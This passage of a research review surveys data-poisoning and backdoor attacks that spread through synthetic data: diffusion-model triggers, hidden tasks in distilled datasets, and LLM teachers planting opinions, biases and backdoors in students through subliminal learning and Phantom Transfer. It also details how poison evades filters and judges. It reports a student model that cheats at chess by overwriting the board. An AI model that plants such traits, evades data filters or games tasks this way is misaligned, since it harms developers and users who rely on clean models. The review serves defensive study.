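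During training, the attacker adds a pattern to a small patch of the noise, and ordinary random noise sometimes resembles that pattern closely enough to set off the backdoor by accident. This happens more often with smaller patches. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, ordinary noise set off the backdoor in about 15% of pictures with a 4-by-4-pixel trigger and about 1% with an 8-by-8 trigger. Training pairs the trigger with every class but changes the desired output only for the victim class, so pictures of other classes almost never contained the mark.

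The attacker also chooses when the trigger appears during the 1,000 denoising steps. Triggers in the first half or the middle worked, but those in the last 500 steps mostly failed, probably because the picture's main content is settled by then.

In the tests, the mark was a magenta square of 8 by 8 pixels, which a program can easily count. Aiken and colleagues used CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CALISA, their own new set of 40 classes of Canadian and US traffic signs. They tried three attacks:

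- In a *one-to-one* attack, a request for the victim class sometimes produces a picture of one particular other class, with the square on it.
- In a *same-class* attack, the picture shows the requested class, with the square on it. The label is correct, so a person checking the data has less reason to be suspicious.
- In an *all-to-one* attack, the picture can show any other class, with the square on it.

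They then trained a classifier on each synthetic dataset. In the table, the tainted share is the percentage of victim-class pictures that contained the square when the generator started from ordinary noise. The last column gives results for DDIM, the faster generation method, and the other columns give results for the original step-by-step method.

| Dataset | Attack | Tainted share (%) | Change in FID | Classifier accuracy, clean pictures (%) | ASR (%) | ASR with DDIM (%) |
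|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | – | – | 84.1 | 11.6 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | One-to-one | 28.5 | +0.22 | 82.7 | 90.6 | 69.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same-class | 8.8 | +0.19 | 83.1 | 96.5 | 49.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | All-to-one | 15.0 | −1.79 | 82.8 | 95.0 | 69.4 |
| GTSRB | None | – | – | 98.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| GTSRB | One-to-one | 22.3 | −1.03 | 97.8 | 80.3 | 98.5 |
| GTSRB | Same-class | 11.5 | −1.00 | 98.3 | 28.4 | 17.6 |
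| GTSRB | All-to-one | 6.2 | −0.81 | 97.6 | 98.5 | 79.0 |
| CALISA | None | – | – | 98.2 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| CALISA | One-to-one | 2.7 | −0.33 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 53.8 |
| CALISA | Same-class | 11.7 | −0.29 | 97.3 | 64.4 | 28.6 |
| CALISA | All-to-one | 18.4 | −0.20 | 97.5 | 86.9 | 96.5 |

A developer who checked only accuracy and FID would have had little reason to worry. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 1.4 percentage points with the original method and 4.7 with DDIM. (The paper's text reports a drop of about 12% on CIFAR-10, which doesn't match its own figures.) FID was slightly better than the clean generator's in seven of the nine cases. But four other fast generation methods made FID worse on GTSRB, raising it by 4.6 to 6.3.

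The one-to-one result on CALISA is the most striking. The generator made 1,000 pictures per class, so a tainted share of 2.7% means about 27 pictures out of 40,000 in total. The labels on these pictures contradicted their content, so only the square predicted the label, and training strongly favored learning it. In the same-class attack, the content already predicts the label, which probably explains the lower success rates on traffic signs. But with DDIM, the one-to-one rate on CALISA fell to 53.8%, even though the tainted share was slightly larger, at 3.9%. Aiken and colleagues give one figure for each setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

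The one-to-one attack also didn't work as intended. The square should have caused only victim-class pictures to be misclassified, but it affected other classes too. Aiken and colleagues conclude that the method isn't yet suitable for one-to-one attacks on classifiers. This may be because of how the pictures are labeled. A developer labels each picture with the class they requested, so a picture of the target class with a square on it gets the victim's label. This teaches the classifier to associate the square with the victim class, whereas the attacker wanted it to classify victim-class pictures with the square as the target. The high success rates are good evidence that the square controls the classifier, but not that the attacker can choose which inputs it affects.

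Aiken and colleagues tried ELIJAH, a defence that reconstructs triggers. They counted an attempt as successful if the reconstructed trigger produced the square more often than ordinary noise did. With its original setting, ELIJAH succeeded in none of 15 attempts on CIFAR-10, all 15 on GTSRB and 12 of 15 on CALISA. A different setting raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 6. They still consider the defence impractical, because the defender has to repeat the search for every class and then inspect hundreds of pictures for each reconstructed trigger.

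It would be simpler to inspect the generator's ordinary output, because a backdoor that activates without the attacker's help must also appear there. If 28.5% of the generated pictures of the victim class are tainted, a sample of ten has a 97% chance of including at least one with the square. If 2.7% are tainted, a sample of a hundred has a 94% chance. Checking a hundred pictures in each of CALISA's 40 classes is tedious but possible. A subtler mark would be much harder to see, but it might also be harder to pass on.

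### Correctly labelled pictures with a hidden pattern

The noise trigger may not be necessary. With the original generation method, adding it to the noise raised the tainted share by less than six percentage points in eight of the nine cases, so an attacker could only put the mark on some of the generator's training pictures and skip the trigger.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, tested this simpler attack with subtler marks. The attacker adds a pattern to the training pictures of one class, keeps the correct labels, and trains a generator in the usual way. The generator learns the pattern as part of what that class looks like. A developer then trains a classifier on equal numbers of real and generated pictures. If there are ten classes and the generator always reproduces the pattern, 5% of the classifier's training pictures contain it.

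The table uses CIFAR-10 to compare this route with putting the same pattern directly into the classifier's training data. The first column lists existing backdoor attacks. "All" and "half" refer to the share of the target class that the attacker marked.

| Pattern | ASR direct, all (%) | ASR through generator, all (%) | ASR direct, half (%) | ASR through generator, half (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
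| SIG | 96.8 | 99.6 | 91.4 | 76.3 |
| LC | 67.3 | 72.2 | 36.2 | 14.1 |
| Narcissus | 98.8 | 63.3 | 97.9 | 58.6 |
| COMBAT | 97.7 | 75.0 | 93.3 | 63.5 |

The generator preserved the simple patterns, SIG and LC, well when the attacker marked the whole class. Narcissus and COMBAT rely on finer detail and lost part of their effect. Marking only half of the class weakened the attack more when the pattern had to pass through a generator, because the generator then reproduced the pattern less consistently.

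FID stayed between 8.99 and 9.47, compared with 9.03 for a clean generator. The classifiers reached about 94.3% accuracy on clean pictures, slightly better than the 93.8% they reached on real data alone. The developer therefore has a reason to keep using the tainted generator.

These generators learned from scratch, which takes a lot of compute for large pictures. A real attacker would be more likely to fine-tune an existing model, but this turned out to be much harder. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on marked pictures in the ordinary way, the resulting classifier's ASR was only 2.5%, and FID was 79.2 instead of 23.1. Stable Diffusion compresses pictures into embeddings that lose fine detail, and its denoiser tends to remove faint patterns as if they were noise. Changing the pattern so that it survives blurring and adding extra training terms raised the ASR to 46.5%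 and lowered FID to 24.8. One of those terms keeps the pattern out of the other classes. Without it, the ASR was 0.2%, presumably because a pattern that appears in every class doesn't help a classifier tell them apart.

In another test, the backdoor worked up to 64.5% of the time even with a trusted encoder. The developer froze a clean CLIP encoder and trained only a small classifier on its embeddings of generated pictures. Lu and colleagues also applied two standard defences to the finished classifiers, and both failed. One removes parts of the network that clean pictures rarely activate, and the other tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class. Checking the generated pictures might work better, at least against patterns that are the same on every picture, because averaging many pictures of one class would blur their content and leave the pattern.

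### False correlations in generated pictures

Associative poisoning does not alter any individual picture. The proof of how it changes a correlation covers only the training set, so Mohus and colleagues trained generators to measure how much of the change appeared in their output. They used a GAN called Diffusion-GAN and a diffusion model called DDPM-IP, with faces from CelebA and food photographs from Recipe1M. For each setting, they trained ten models from different random starting points, and each model took four to eight days to train. They then used separate classifiers to detect which features the generated pictures had.

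| Features | Generator | Correlation, clean → poisoned | Mutual information, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth, lipstick | Diffusion-GAN | 0.131 → 0.483 | 0.008 → 0.119 |
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion-GAN | −0.135 → 0.440 | 0.009 → 0.093 |
| Open mouth, lipstick | DDPM-IP | 0.018 → 0.201 | 0.000 → 0.022 |
| High cheekbones, male | DDPM-IP | −0.063 → 0.161 | 0.002 → 0.012 |
| Olive oil, eggs | Diffusion-GAN | −0.143 → −0.117 | 0.010 → 0.007 |
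| Vanilla extract, baking soda | Diffusion-GAN | 0.000 → 0.275 | 0.000 → 0.031 |

The correlation rose by a statistically significant amount in all six cases, though the rise was tiny for olive oil and eggs. Those two ingredients were still negatively correlated afterwards, so their mutual information fell, as the theory predicts for an attack that hasn't yet reached independence. Neither ingredient is usually visible in a finished dish, which may explain why the generator learned so little. Vanilla extract and baking soda are invisible too, but both suggest cakes and biscuits, which are easy to recognise.

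Mohus and colleagues give two reasons why the change is smaller in generated pictures than in the training set. Training rewards a generator more for realistic pictures than for exact statistics, and the classifiers that detect the features make mistakes. These mistakes can greatly lower the measured correlation. If two features each occur in half of the pictures and a classifier randomly mislabels each one 10% of the time, the measured correlation is only 64% of the true one (0.8 × 0.8).

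The clean models support this explanation. In CelebA, the correlation between high cheekbones and being male is about −0.24. The clean Diffusion-GAN models reproduced 56% of it and the clean DDPM-IP models 26%. The largest possible attack would raise the correlation in the training set to about 0.94. If the experiment used that attack, the poisoned models reproduced 47% and 17% of it, respectively. The generators weakened the genuine correlation almost as much as the false one, so there is little sign that they filtered out the poison in particular. A more accurate generator would probably pass on more of the false correlation.

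The experiment most likely used the same replacement pictures repeatedly, about seven times each if it used the largest attack, which replaces 58% of the training set. That attack needs 35,085 pictures of men with high cheekbones. Mohus and colleagues took replacements from a hold-out set containing 20% of CelebA, about 40,500 pictures, and only about 5,300 of those show such men. Using each picture once would replace about 9% of the training set and raise the correlation only to about −0.06. Adding the validation pictures, another 20% of CelebA, would raise it to about 0.11. Diffusion-GAN's pictures had a correlation of 0.44, so the training set must have contained many more replacements than the two sets could supply without repeats.

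Mohus and colleagues also varied the attacker's share of the data from 5% to 30% for open mouths and lipstick, again with ten models at each level. The correlation rose steadily with the attacker's share. The difference from clean models was statistically significant from 10% upwards, and controlling 10% of the data is a more realistic assumption than replacing over half of it. These models had received less than half of the training used in the main tests.

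There is weaker evidence that the attack would go unnoticed. The tests found no significant change in how common each feature was, but the models varied so much that the tests could have missed a moderate change. Among the 20 Diffusion-GAN models in the cheekbone test, clean and poisoned, the share of faces with high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51%, with a median of about 21%, compared with 45% in CelebA. FID differed significantly between clean and poisoned models in three of the six cases, and the poisoned models were worse in two of those three. Mohus and colleagues point out that a developer normally has no clean model for comparison.

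The version for continuous features mostly failed. Only one of six attempts to change the correlations between average colours in Diffusion-GAN's pictures had a significant effect. On DDPM-IP, an attack meant to strengthen the correlation between green and blue weakened it. Red, green and blue are already strongly correlated in photographs, which leaves little room to strengthen the correlation.

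### Tables spoiled by an insider

False correlations, such as one between a diagnosis and a patient's sex, would do the most harm in medical or financial tables, but Mohus and colleagues tested only images. Research on synthetic tables has concentrated on privacy. For example, *Synthetic Tabular Data* (Cormode, Ullah and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks that try to recover information about the original records.

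Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data*, study an attacker who wants to make the synthetic table useless. In their scenario, an organisation can't share its real records, so it releases synthetic ones, sometimes with a specialist company's help. The attacker works for the organisation or the company, or has broken into the systems of either. The recipients never see the real records, so they can't check the synthetic ones against them.

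Since the attacker doesn't know what the recipients will do with the table, Liu and colleagues assume that the best strategy is to make it as different as possible from the real one. One of their two main attacks flips a share of the labels, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000. The other keeps only the columns most useful for predicting the label and removes or blanks out the rest.

They tested three generators: a GAN (CTGAN), a variational autoencoder (TVAE), and a normalising flow (NFLOW), which turns random numbers into table rows through reversible steps. The data were the Adult census records, a table on law students, and a table on bank loans. They measured the difference between real and synthetic tables with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the amount of probability that has to move to make them match, multiplied by how far it moves. They measured usefulness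 by training three types of classifier on synthetic data and testing them on real data. All figures are percentage changes from an unattacked table, averaged over the generators and datasets.

| Attack | Wasserstein distance | Accuracy, logistic regression | Accuracy, random forest | Accuracy, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10% of columns | +2,927 | −2.0 | −11.8 | −8.9 |
| Keep 30% of columns | +650 | −2.0 | −6.4 | −2.8 |
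| Keep 50% of columns | +430 | −24.6 | −21.5 | −23.0 |
| Flip 10% of labels | +388 | −1.3 | −4.7 | −2.9 |
| Flip 30% of labels | +284 | −2.1 | −9.4 | −4.3 |
| Flip 50% of labels | +295 | −43.2 | −41.0 | −44.0 |

These results undercut the assumption behind the attacks. Keeping 10% of the columns increased the distance by 2,927%, compared with 430% for keeping 50%, yet it did less than half as much harm to the neural network. Flipping half of the labels did far more damage than flipping 10%, but it increased the distance less. Liu and colleagues write in their results that keeping the fewest columns harmed accuracy most, but the column figures show the opposite. In their discussion, they acknowledge that the distance doesn't reliably predict the loss of usefulness.

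The label is one column among many, so a distance computed over the whole table gives it little weight, but a classifier depends on it entirely. Flipping half of the labels at random removes all the information in them, so a classifier trained on them can do no better than guessing. A fall from 89% accuracy to the 50% expected from guessing is a relative drop of 44%.

It is harder to explain why keeping more of the useful columns would do more harm. One generator may have failed badly on one dataset and lowered the average, or the figures may contain an error. In either case, distance isn't a reliable measure of whether a table is useful or whether the attack has worked.

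The damage also depended on which model the recipient trained on the table. Adding strong random noise to the finished synthetic data reduced the accuracy of logistic regression by 41%, but that of random forests by less than 1%. Training the generator for too short a time reduced accuracy by only 1% to 2%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that even small changes to the real data can cause substantial harm, but flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than 5%. The most harmful attacks were crude, and some are easy to notice without the real records. For example, keeping only 10% of the columns in a twelve-column table leaves about one, and a recipient would see that the rest were blank. Associative poisoning would be much harder to spot, but its effect on synthetic tables has not been tested.

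### Hidden tasks in distilled datasets

*Dataset distillation* compresses a large dataset into a few synthetic examples, chosen so that a model trained on them performs almost as well as one trained on the original. Developers may download distilled sets to save time and computation. In *Osmosis Distillation*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) hide a second task in such a set. A model trained on it might classify everyday objects, as its owner intended, and also recognize handwritten digits for the attacker.

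The attacker first pairs each class of the original task with a class of the hidden one, for example cats with the digit 3. A network then blends a picture of a cat, $x_o$, with a picture of a 3, $x_h$, into a new picture $x_c$. Its training reduces

$$\lambda_v\,\|x_c-x_o\|+\lambda_s\,\|F(x_c)-F(x_h)\|$$

where $F$ is an existing encoder and the two $\lambda$s set the balance. The first term makes the new picture look like the cat, and the second gives it an embedding like that of the 3. Nightshade uses the same kind of mismatch between what people see and what the embedding represents.

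The attacker then distils the blended pictures into a small set, making each image by joining realistic-looking pieces of four of them. The attacker adjusts this set further so that a model trained on it follows nearly the same training path as one trained on all the blended pictures. Unlike a backdoor, the attack needs no trigger, so anyone who shows the finished model an ordinary handwritten 3 gets the answer "cat", which the attacker reads as 3.

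With 50 images per class, models performed the hidden task with over 96% accuracy when it had ten classes and over 64% when it had a hundred. Their accuracy on the original task was within 1.52 percentage points of that of models trained on a clean distilled set of the same size. The attack also worked when the victim used a different type of network than the attacker. With CIFAR-10 as the original task and digits as the hidden one, success ranged from 95.5% to 98.8% across four network designs.

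"The fewest samples" in the title refers to the size of the released set. The attacker makes every image in that set, so the poison rate is 100% unless the victim adds other data. When Shi and colleagues mixed in real pictures, the hidden task lost little accuracy until real pictures made up more than half of the data, and it failed quickly once their share exceeded 70%. A developer with that many real pictures has less need for a distilled set.

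The defence tests are not very informative. One detector, STRIP, looks for the effect of a trigger, but this attack uses no trigger. Training with differential privacy stopped the hidden task only with settings so strict that the original task failed too. It is also unclear what most attackers would gain, since anyone can easily train a digit reader. Shi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use the victim's computers for illegal work and leave the victim with the legal risk.

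*Dark Distillation* (2025) describes how an attacker can add a backdoor to a dataset that someone else has distilled, without the original data or any knowledge of the distillation method. This contradicts a common belief that distilled datasets resist backdoors. Developers who download a distilled dataset therefore have to trust both its creators and anyone who could have altered their copy.

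## Experiments on language models trained on other models' text

Developers routinely train language models on text that other models wrote, because it is cheap and they can request exactly the kind they need. Whether a corrupted teacher model also corrupts the student models trained on its text depends heavily on what the developer asks the teacher to write.

### Why ordinary poison mostly dies out

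Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, poisoned teacher models in the usual way and measured how often the attacker's message appeared in their output. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on a few thousand questions and answers from public collections, 2% of them poisoned. In three of the experiments, the attacker wanted the model to express a fixed opinion of Donald Trump, give a false value for the mathematical constant e, or recommend OpenAI as the best technology company. The teacher then answered new questions from the same collections, as it would for a developer generating training data. The *infection rate* is the share of these answers that contain the attacker's message.

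One version of the poison made the teacher state the false value of e every time the researchers tested for it, yet only 0.22% of its answers to ordinary questions contained the error. Five existing backdoor attacks had infection rates between 0% and 0.45%. (The paper's text puts ordinary infection rates below 0.1%, but its own results go up to 1.1%.)

To explain this, Liang and colleagues examined about 4.3 million questions from three public collections. At most 0.24% of the questions in any collection touched on the poisoned topic, so the developer almost never asks the teacher about the one subject on which it has learned to misbehave. Adding more poison on that subject doesn't help, because the attacker doesn't control the questions.

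This protection is weaker for a developer who wants text on a particular subject, because someone generating data about politics will ask about politicians. A low rate can also produce many examples in a large dataset, since 0.24% of a million answers is 2,400. In other experiments, as few as 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

### Hiding a message in unrelated answers

In the Virus Infection Attack, the attacker inserts the message into ordinary answers on other subjects instead of adding examples about the topic, so the teacher learns to produce the message whatever the question. A search chooses where in each answer to put the message, and some versions add connecting text so that it reads more smoothly. The table gives infection rates, all at a poison rate of 2%.

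| Message | Ordinary poisoning (%) | Infection attack, best placement (%) | Infection attack in related answers (%) | The same, with smoother wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a politician | 0.2 | 85.6 | 57.9 | 23.0 |
| False value of e | 1.1 | 62.4 | 57.5 | 14.5 |
| Recommendation of a company | 0.1 | 87.8 | 58.9 | 58.0 |

For the backdoors, infection rates rose to between 22% and 67%. Liang and colleagues also trained a chain of five models, each on the output of the previous one. Ordinary poison lost most of its effect after the first model, while the infection attack stayed as strong or grew stronger.

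These rates are surprisingly high, since a model that reproduced its training data faithfully would put the message in about 2% of its answers. Only messages placed at the very start of an answer stayed below that rate. Long answers have many places where the message can appear, which may explain part of the increase. Liang and colleagues repeated only some of their experiments, so the exact figures need confirmation.

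The attack also has drawbacks. It often weakened the backdoor in the teacher, in one case cutting its success rate from 100% to 18.5%, although mixing both kinds of poison recovered most of the loss. The message also appears openly in the text. In one example, a travel itinerary for Africa includes a remark about Trump. Even at the lowest rate in the last column, a developer who read 20 answers would have a 96% chance of seeing the message at least once.

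An automatic check did less well at finding the poisoned examples. It looks for sudden changes in how predictable the text is, and it caught 87% of them when the message was in a random place, but only 33% when the attacker placed the message carefully and smoothed the wording. It also wrongly flagged 14% of clean examples. Counting repeated sentences might work better, because the attacker used only three wordings of each message.

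### Subliminal learning

In the owl experiment described earlier, Cloud and colleagues prompted the teacher to prefer owls and asked it to continue short lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned the student on the rest, so the training data never mentioned owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, and those students named their teacher's favourite almost every time.

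Harmful traits can spread in the same way. Hughes's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* reports on the finding that models can acquire violent tendencies from data with no mention of violence. Liu and colleagues trained a student model on number lists from a malicious teacher model, after which 29.55% of the student's valid responses were malicious.

The owl preference did not spread from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which fits the theorem about imitation. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found the same limit with a different trait. A Qwen student got better at counting letters after training on unrelated text from a Qwen teacher that was good at the task. Nemotron, a student from another model family, scored 9.5% after training on that text and 9.3% after training on text from an ordinary Qwen model. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%,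 so it was able to learn the task.

### Phantom Transfer

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report that a hidden preference can pass even between different model families. Teacher models that favoured Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom wrote short answers to everyday instructions. Filters removed answers that referred to the favoured subject or showed any detectable sympathy for it. The remaining data looked like ordinary examples of concise answers. Students trained on it were much more likely to name the subject as their favourite of its kind than students trained on clean data, which almost never did.

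The effect appeared in nearly all combinations of two teachers, Gemma-3 and GPT-4.1, with four students from three families, but its strength varied greatly. With Gemma-3 as the teacher, a Qwen3 student named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12% of the time, while a Gemma-4 student named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38% of the time.

Draganov and colleagues then tried to clean the data. In the table, the "informed judge" is a language model that was told exactly how the attack worked and which subject it favoured, and then removed suspicious answers. For paraphrasing, a different model rewrote every answer. The figures are the share of 50 questions that the student answered with the teacher's favourite. "None" means the researchers removed only a random 10% of the data.

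| Subject | GPT-4.1: none (%) | Informed judge (%) | Paraphrasing (%) | GPT-4.1 Mini: none (%) | Informed judge (%) | Paraphrasing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 | 66 | 46 | 32 |
| Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 | 78 | 68 | 24 |
| Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 | 59 | 55 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 | 36 | 32 | 52 |

They describe the effects of the judge and of paraphrasing as marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing. On average, it cut the rate from 57% to 39% in GPT-4.1 and from 60% to 33% in the smaller model. The remaining rates are still surprisingly high, perhaps partly because very short answers leave little to rewrite. In one example, the paraphrase of "Charlotte Bronte" was "By Charlotte Bronte".

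The paper's 11 defences include random removal, which serves as a comparison. Of the other ten, only a classifier stopped an attack completely, and it was trained on samples of the actual poison for all four subjects, which no real defender would have. It reduced the rate for Stalin to 0% in GPT-4.1 Mini, but left the rates for the other subjects at 34% to 56%.

These datasets were an unusually hard test for the filters because every example came from the biased teacher, so whatever remained after filtering was still entirely poisoned. The more telling result is that the main filters could hardly recognise the poison, flagging at most 6% of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which they flagged clean ones. On two older covert attacks, however, the informed judge removed every poisoned example and no clean one.

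Draganov and colleagues also built a backdoored version, in which the student favoured Catholicism mainly when the question mentioned Reagan. Asking models directly about their preferences revealed something odd in 100% of tests of the ordinary attack and 30% of tests of a clean model. Direct questioning worked much less well on the backdoored models, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it.

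### Why the results on different models disagree

The most important difference is probably the kind of data. Cloud and colleagues used lists of numbers, which don't naturally express a love of owls, so transfer must rely on quirks that teacher and student share. Prose involves many small choices of word and tone, and models from different companies have learned similar associations from similar text. The informed judge removed an answer from the pro-British data because it listed "bin liners" among the things people forget for a party. The answers that passed may still contain fainter signs of this kind.

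Two other findings fit this explanation. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers within a teacher's answers, most of the transfer disappeared, whereas the preferences in Phantom Transfer partly survived paraphrasing. Phantom Transfer also worked better with open-ended requests, such as one for a story, than with narrow ones. A student trained on 5,000 answers to very open requests named the teacher's favourite more than half of the time, compared with under 20% for moderately open requests.

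Draganov and colleagues created a bias in a teacher model by altering its internal embeddings. Students usually acquired less of the preference when the training data included the teacher's openly favourable answers than when those answers were filtered out. The researchers call this result confusing, and it means that stating an opinion openly isn't always the best way to pass it on.

Transfer between different models may also be weak rather than absent. In their study of pretraining, Tang and colleagues used only numbers and found weak transfer between unrelated models. Between Pythia and OLMo, two small model families with different architectures, 774 students showed a stronger preference than every comparison student, while chance would rarely produce more than 229. The median gain among those 774 was only 2.5 percentage points, which a smaller experiment could easily miss.

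Tang and colleagues also tried a method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. The preference transferred between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. This is easier to explain than transfer through numbers, because the teacher can give the word "bear" a higher probability even where the text never mentions bears. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely words, ignoring animal names removed most of the transfer. It removed almost all of the transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Filtering the text therefore leaves the main route of transfer in place if the developer still trains on the probabilities.

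Their most useful finding for testing a teacher is that a model's ability to pass on a preference is separate from its ability to acquire one. They saved copies of a small model at different points in its pretraining and used each copy as both teacher and student. Some copies were good teachers but poor students. The product of a teacher score and a student score, corrected for how close the two copies were in pretraining, accounted for 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer across these copies. A teacher that has little effect on a copy of itself may therefore still strongly affect another model.

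### Social bias in stories and code

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, tested whether harmless-looking text can spread prejudice against a chosen group. They weakened a teacher model's safety training, instructed it to hold a stereotype, and had it write stories, code and solutions to maths problems. Filters removed anything that mentioned the group, even indirectly. They then trained three student models on the remaining text, each using text from a teacher in its own model family.

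The test asks questions that the given information cannot settle, such as which of two people committed a crime, so the correct answer is always "unknown". The score is

$$\beta\times(1-\text{accuracy})\times 100$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the wrong answers lean towards the stereotype. With a lean of 0.5 and 40% correct answers, the score is 30. The table shows the increase over the original model, averaged over four stereotypes.

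| Student | Trained on stories | Trained on code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +25.2 | +15.8 |
| Mistral-7B | +19.5 | +2.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +16.4 | +5.5 |

These are the highest scores reached during training, so they overstate the typical effect, but the effect still clearly differs between kinds of text. Maths produced no meaningful increase, presumably because there is little freedom in how to write a correct solution.

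The bias was mostly specific to the chosen group. After training on stories, the Llama student's prejudice against Muslims rose by 31.7 points, while the average for other religious groups fell by 3.0. Both the teacher's stereotype and its weakened safety training contributed to the effect. With stories, the full method raised the Llama student's average score by 21.6 points, but a weakened teacher without the stereotype raised it by only 4.7. A teacher with the stereotype and its safety training intact produced stories that slightly lowered the score.

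Cho and colleagues' own comparison suggests that the attack mostly amplifies biases the student already had, although they argue that it adds a new one. They trained students with stereotypes and with reversed stereotypes, such as the idea that poor people are diligent. The stereotypes raised the share of biased answers to open questions by 26 to 62 percentage points, compared with only 2 to 5 for the reversed versions.

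Transfer between model families was much weaker in Cho and colleagues' experiments than in Phantom Transfer, although stories are prose too. Data from a Llama teacher raised Mistral's average score by 6.6 points and lowered OLMo's by 2.7, whereas data from Mistral's own teacher raised Mistral's score by 19.3. One possible reason for the weaker transfer is that Cho and colleagues used at most 3,700 stories, while the main Phantom Transfer experiments started from 52,000 instructions.

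The paper also reports that training left general ability almost unchanged, but this claim probably rests on a mistake with units. It gives the changes as percentage points, including one of −0.03 on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. That test has 1,319 questions, so one question is worth 0.08 points, more than the reported change. The figures are more likely fractions, which would mean losses of up to 12 percentage points across the tests, large enough for a developer to notice.

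### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A favourite animal is a simple trait that an instruction alone can create. Dubiński and colleagues chose traits that are harder to produce. The hardest was imitating a small random neural network that turns four numbers into four others. This network could not have appeared in any language model's training data, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it.

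In some experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next words, and in others only from the words the teacher generated. For the random network, the table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the correct answers that a model's predictions explain. The other figures are percentages.

| Trait | Teacher | Student given probabilities | Student given text only | For comparison |
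|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a random network ($R^2$) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.27 for a simple linear rule |
| Counting letters | 95.2 | – | 59.8 | 27.3 before training |
| Answering in French after a female name | 95.5 | 23.5 | 8.5 | 0.0 after a male name |
| Cheating at chess | Nearly 100 | 58.3 | – | 10.9 before training |

The backdoor is the most relevant result for an attacker. The students trained only on numbers, with no names and no French, and still acquired both the behaviour and its trigger. The backdoor also worked for female names that the teacher had never seen in training. In the chess experiment, the student could win only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the board. Students of the cheating teacher won 43.2% of their games after training only on numbers. Students of comparison teachers cheated no more often than the original model.

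These results needed favourable conditions. The skill of imitating the random network did not transfer through text alone, although the student learned to answer in the right format. The researchers needed 4.5 million lists of numbers to transfer the backdoor through text, 50 times as many as with probabilities. With probabilities, they also kept only the half of the teacher's answers that were most characteristic of it. The stronger results apply mainly to accidental transfer within a company, because a company that trains a small model to imitate its own large one often uses the probabilities, while an attacker who publishes a text dataset doesn't include them.

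### What carries the signal

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* tested the idea that arbitrary quirks carry the trait. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the numbers reflected meaningful associations, such as cats with nine lives, the noise should have obscured them and weakened the transfer. Instead, the shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama, averaged over ten runs with different noise.

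This supports the explanation for why subliminal learning works better between identical models, since a different student would not share the noise. It isn't conclusive, because noise may also make a student's preferences easier to change, whatever the data contains. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that their test shows sensitivity to noise but doesn't prove that noise causes the effect in ordinary models.

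The quirk can be as simple as how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues measured these frequencies in a biased teacher, then replaced the numbers in an unbiased model's lists with random draws at the same frequencies. Although the order was random, these lists passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers, most of the effect disappeared, so order appears to matter much more in some models than in others.

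Another theory is that the student learns a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal embeddings. Hadley and Gultepe found that when the teacher's bias came from a steering vector, the student learned a very similar one at the same layer of the network, but when the bias came from a written instruction, the student acquired the preference without any such vector. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, in contrast, reports that a vector often approximates traits that began as instructions.

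The skills that Dubiński and colleagues studied don't reduce to one vector either. They trained a vector directly on the random-network task, and its $R^2$ on familiar inputs was 0.39, close to the student's 0.38. When they added 0.5 to every input, the vector's $R^2$ fell to 0.11, while the student's fell only to 0.29.

### Detecting and limiting the transfer

A defender can examine the data before training on it. Hadley and Gultepe calculated the average gradient, the direction in which a dataset would push a clean model's embeddings. The gradient pointed partly towards the teacher's animal when the teacher was biased with a steering vector, more clearly in Gemma than in Llama, but revealed nothing when the teacher was biased with an instruction. Even with steering vectors, they had to compare the gradient with a list of candidate directions, and they doubt that they could have identified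 the animal without one.

Cho and colleagues instead use a measure closely related to the preference gap. They calculate how much more likely an answer becomes under the model when a statement of the suspected stereotype precedes it, and average this over the dataset. They then repeat the calculation with 20 harmless statements of similar form. The check raises an alarm if the suspected stereotype's average is more than three standard deviations above the average for the harmless statements.

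The detection method flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught all six datasets with the religious stereotype but only one of six with the gender stereotype, so it mostly missed weak biases. With only 12 neutral datasets, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 20%. The defender also has to guess which stereotype to test and needs a model from the same family as the one that wrote the data. Other models raised false alarms on neutral text.

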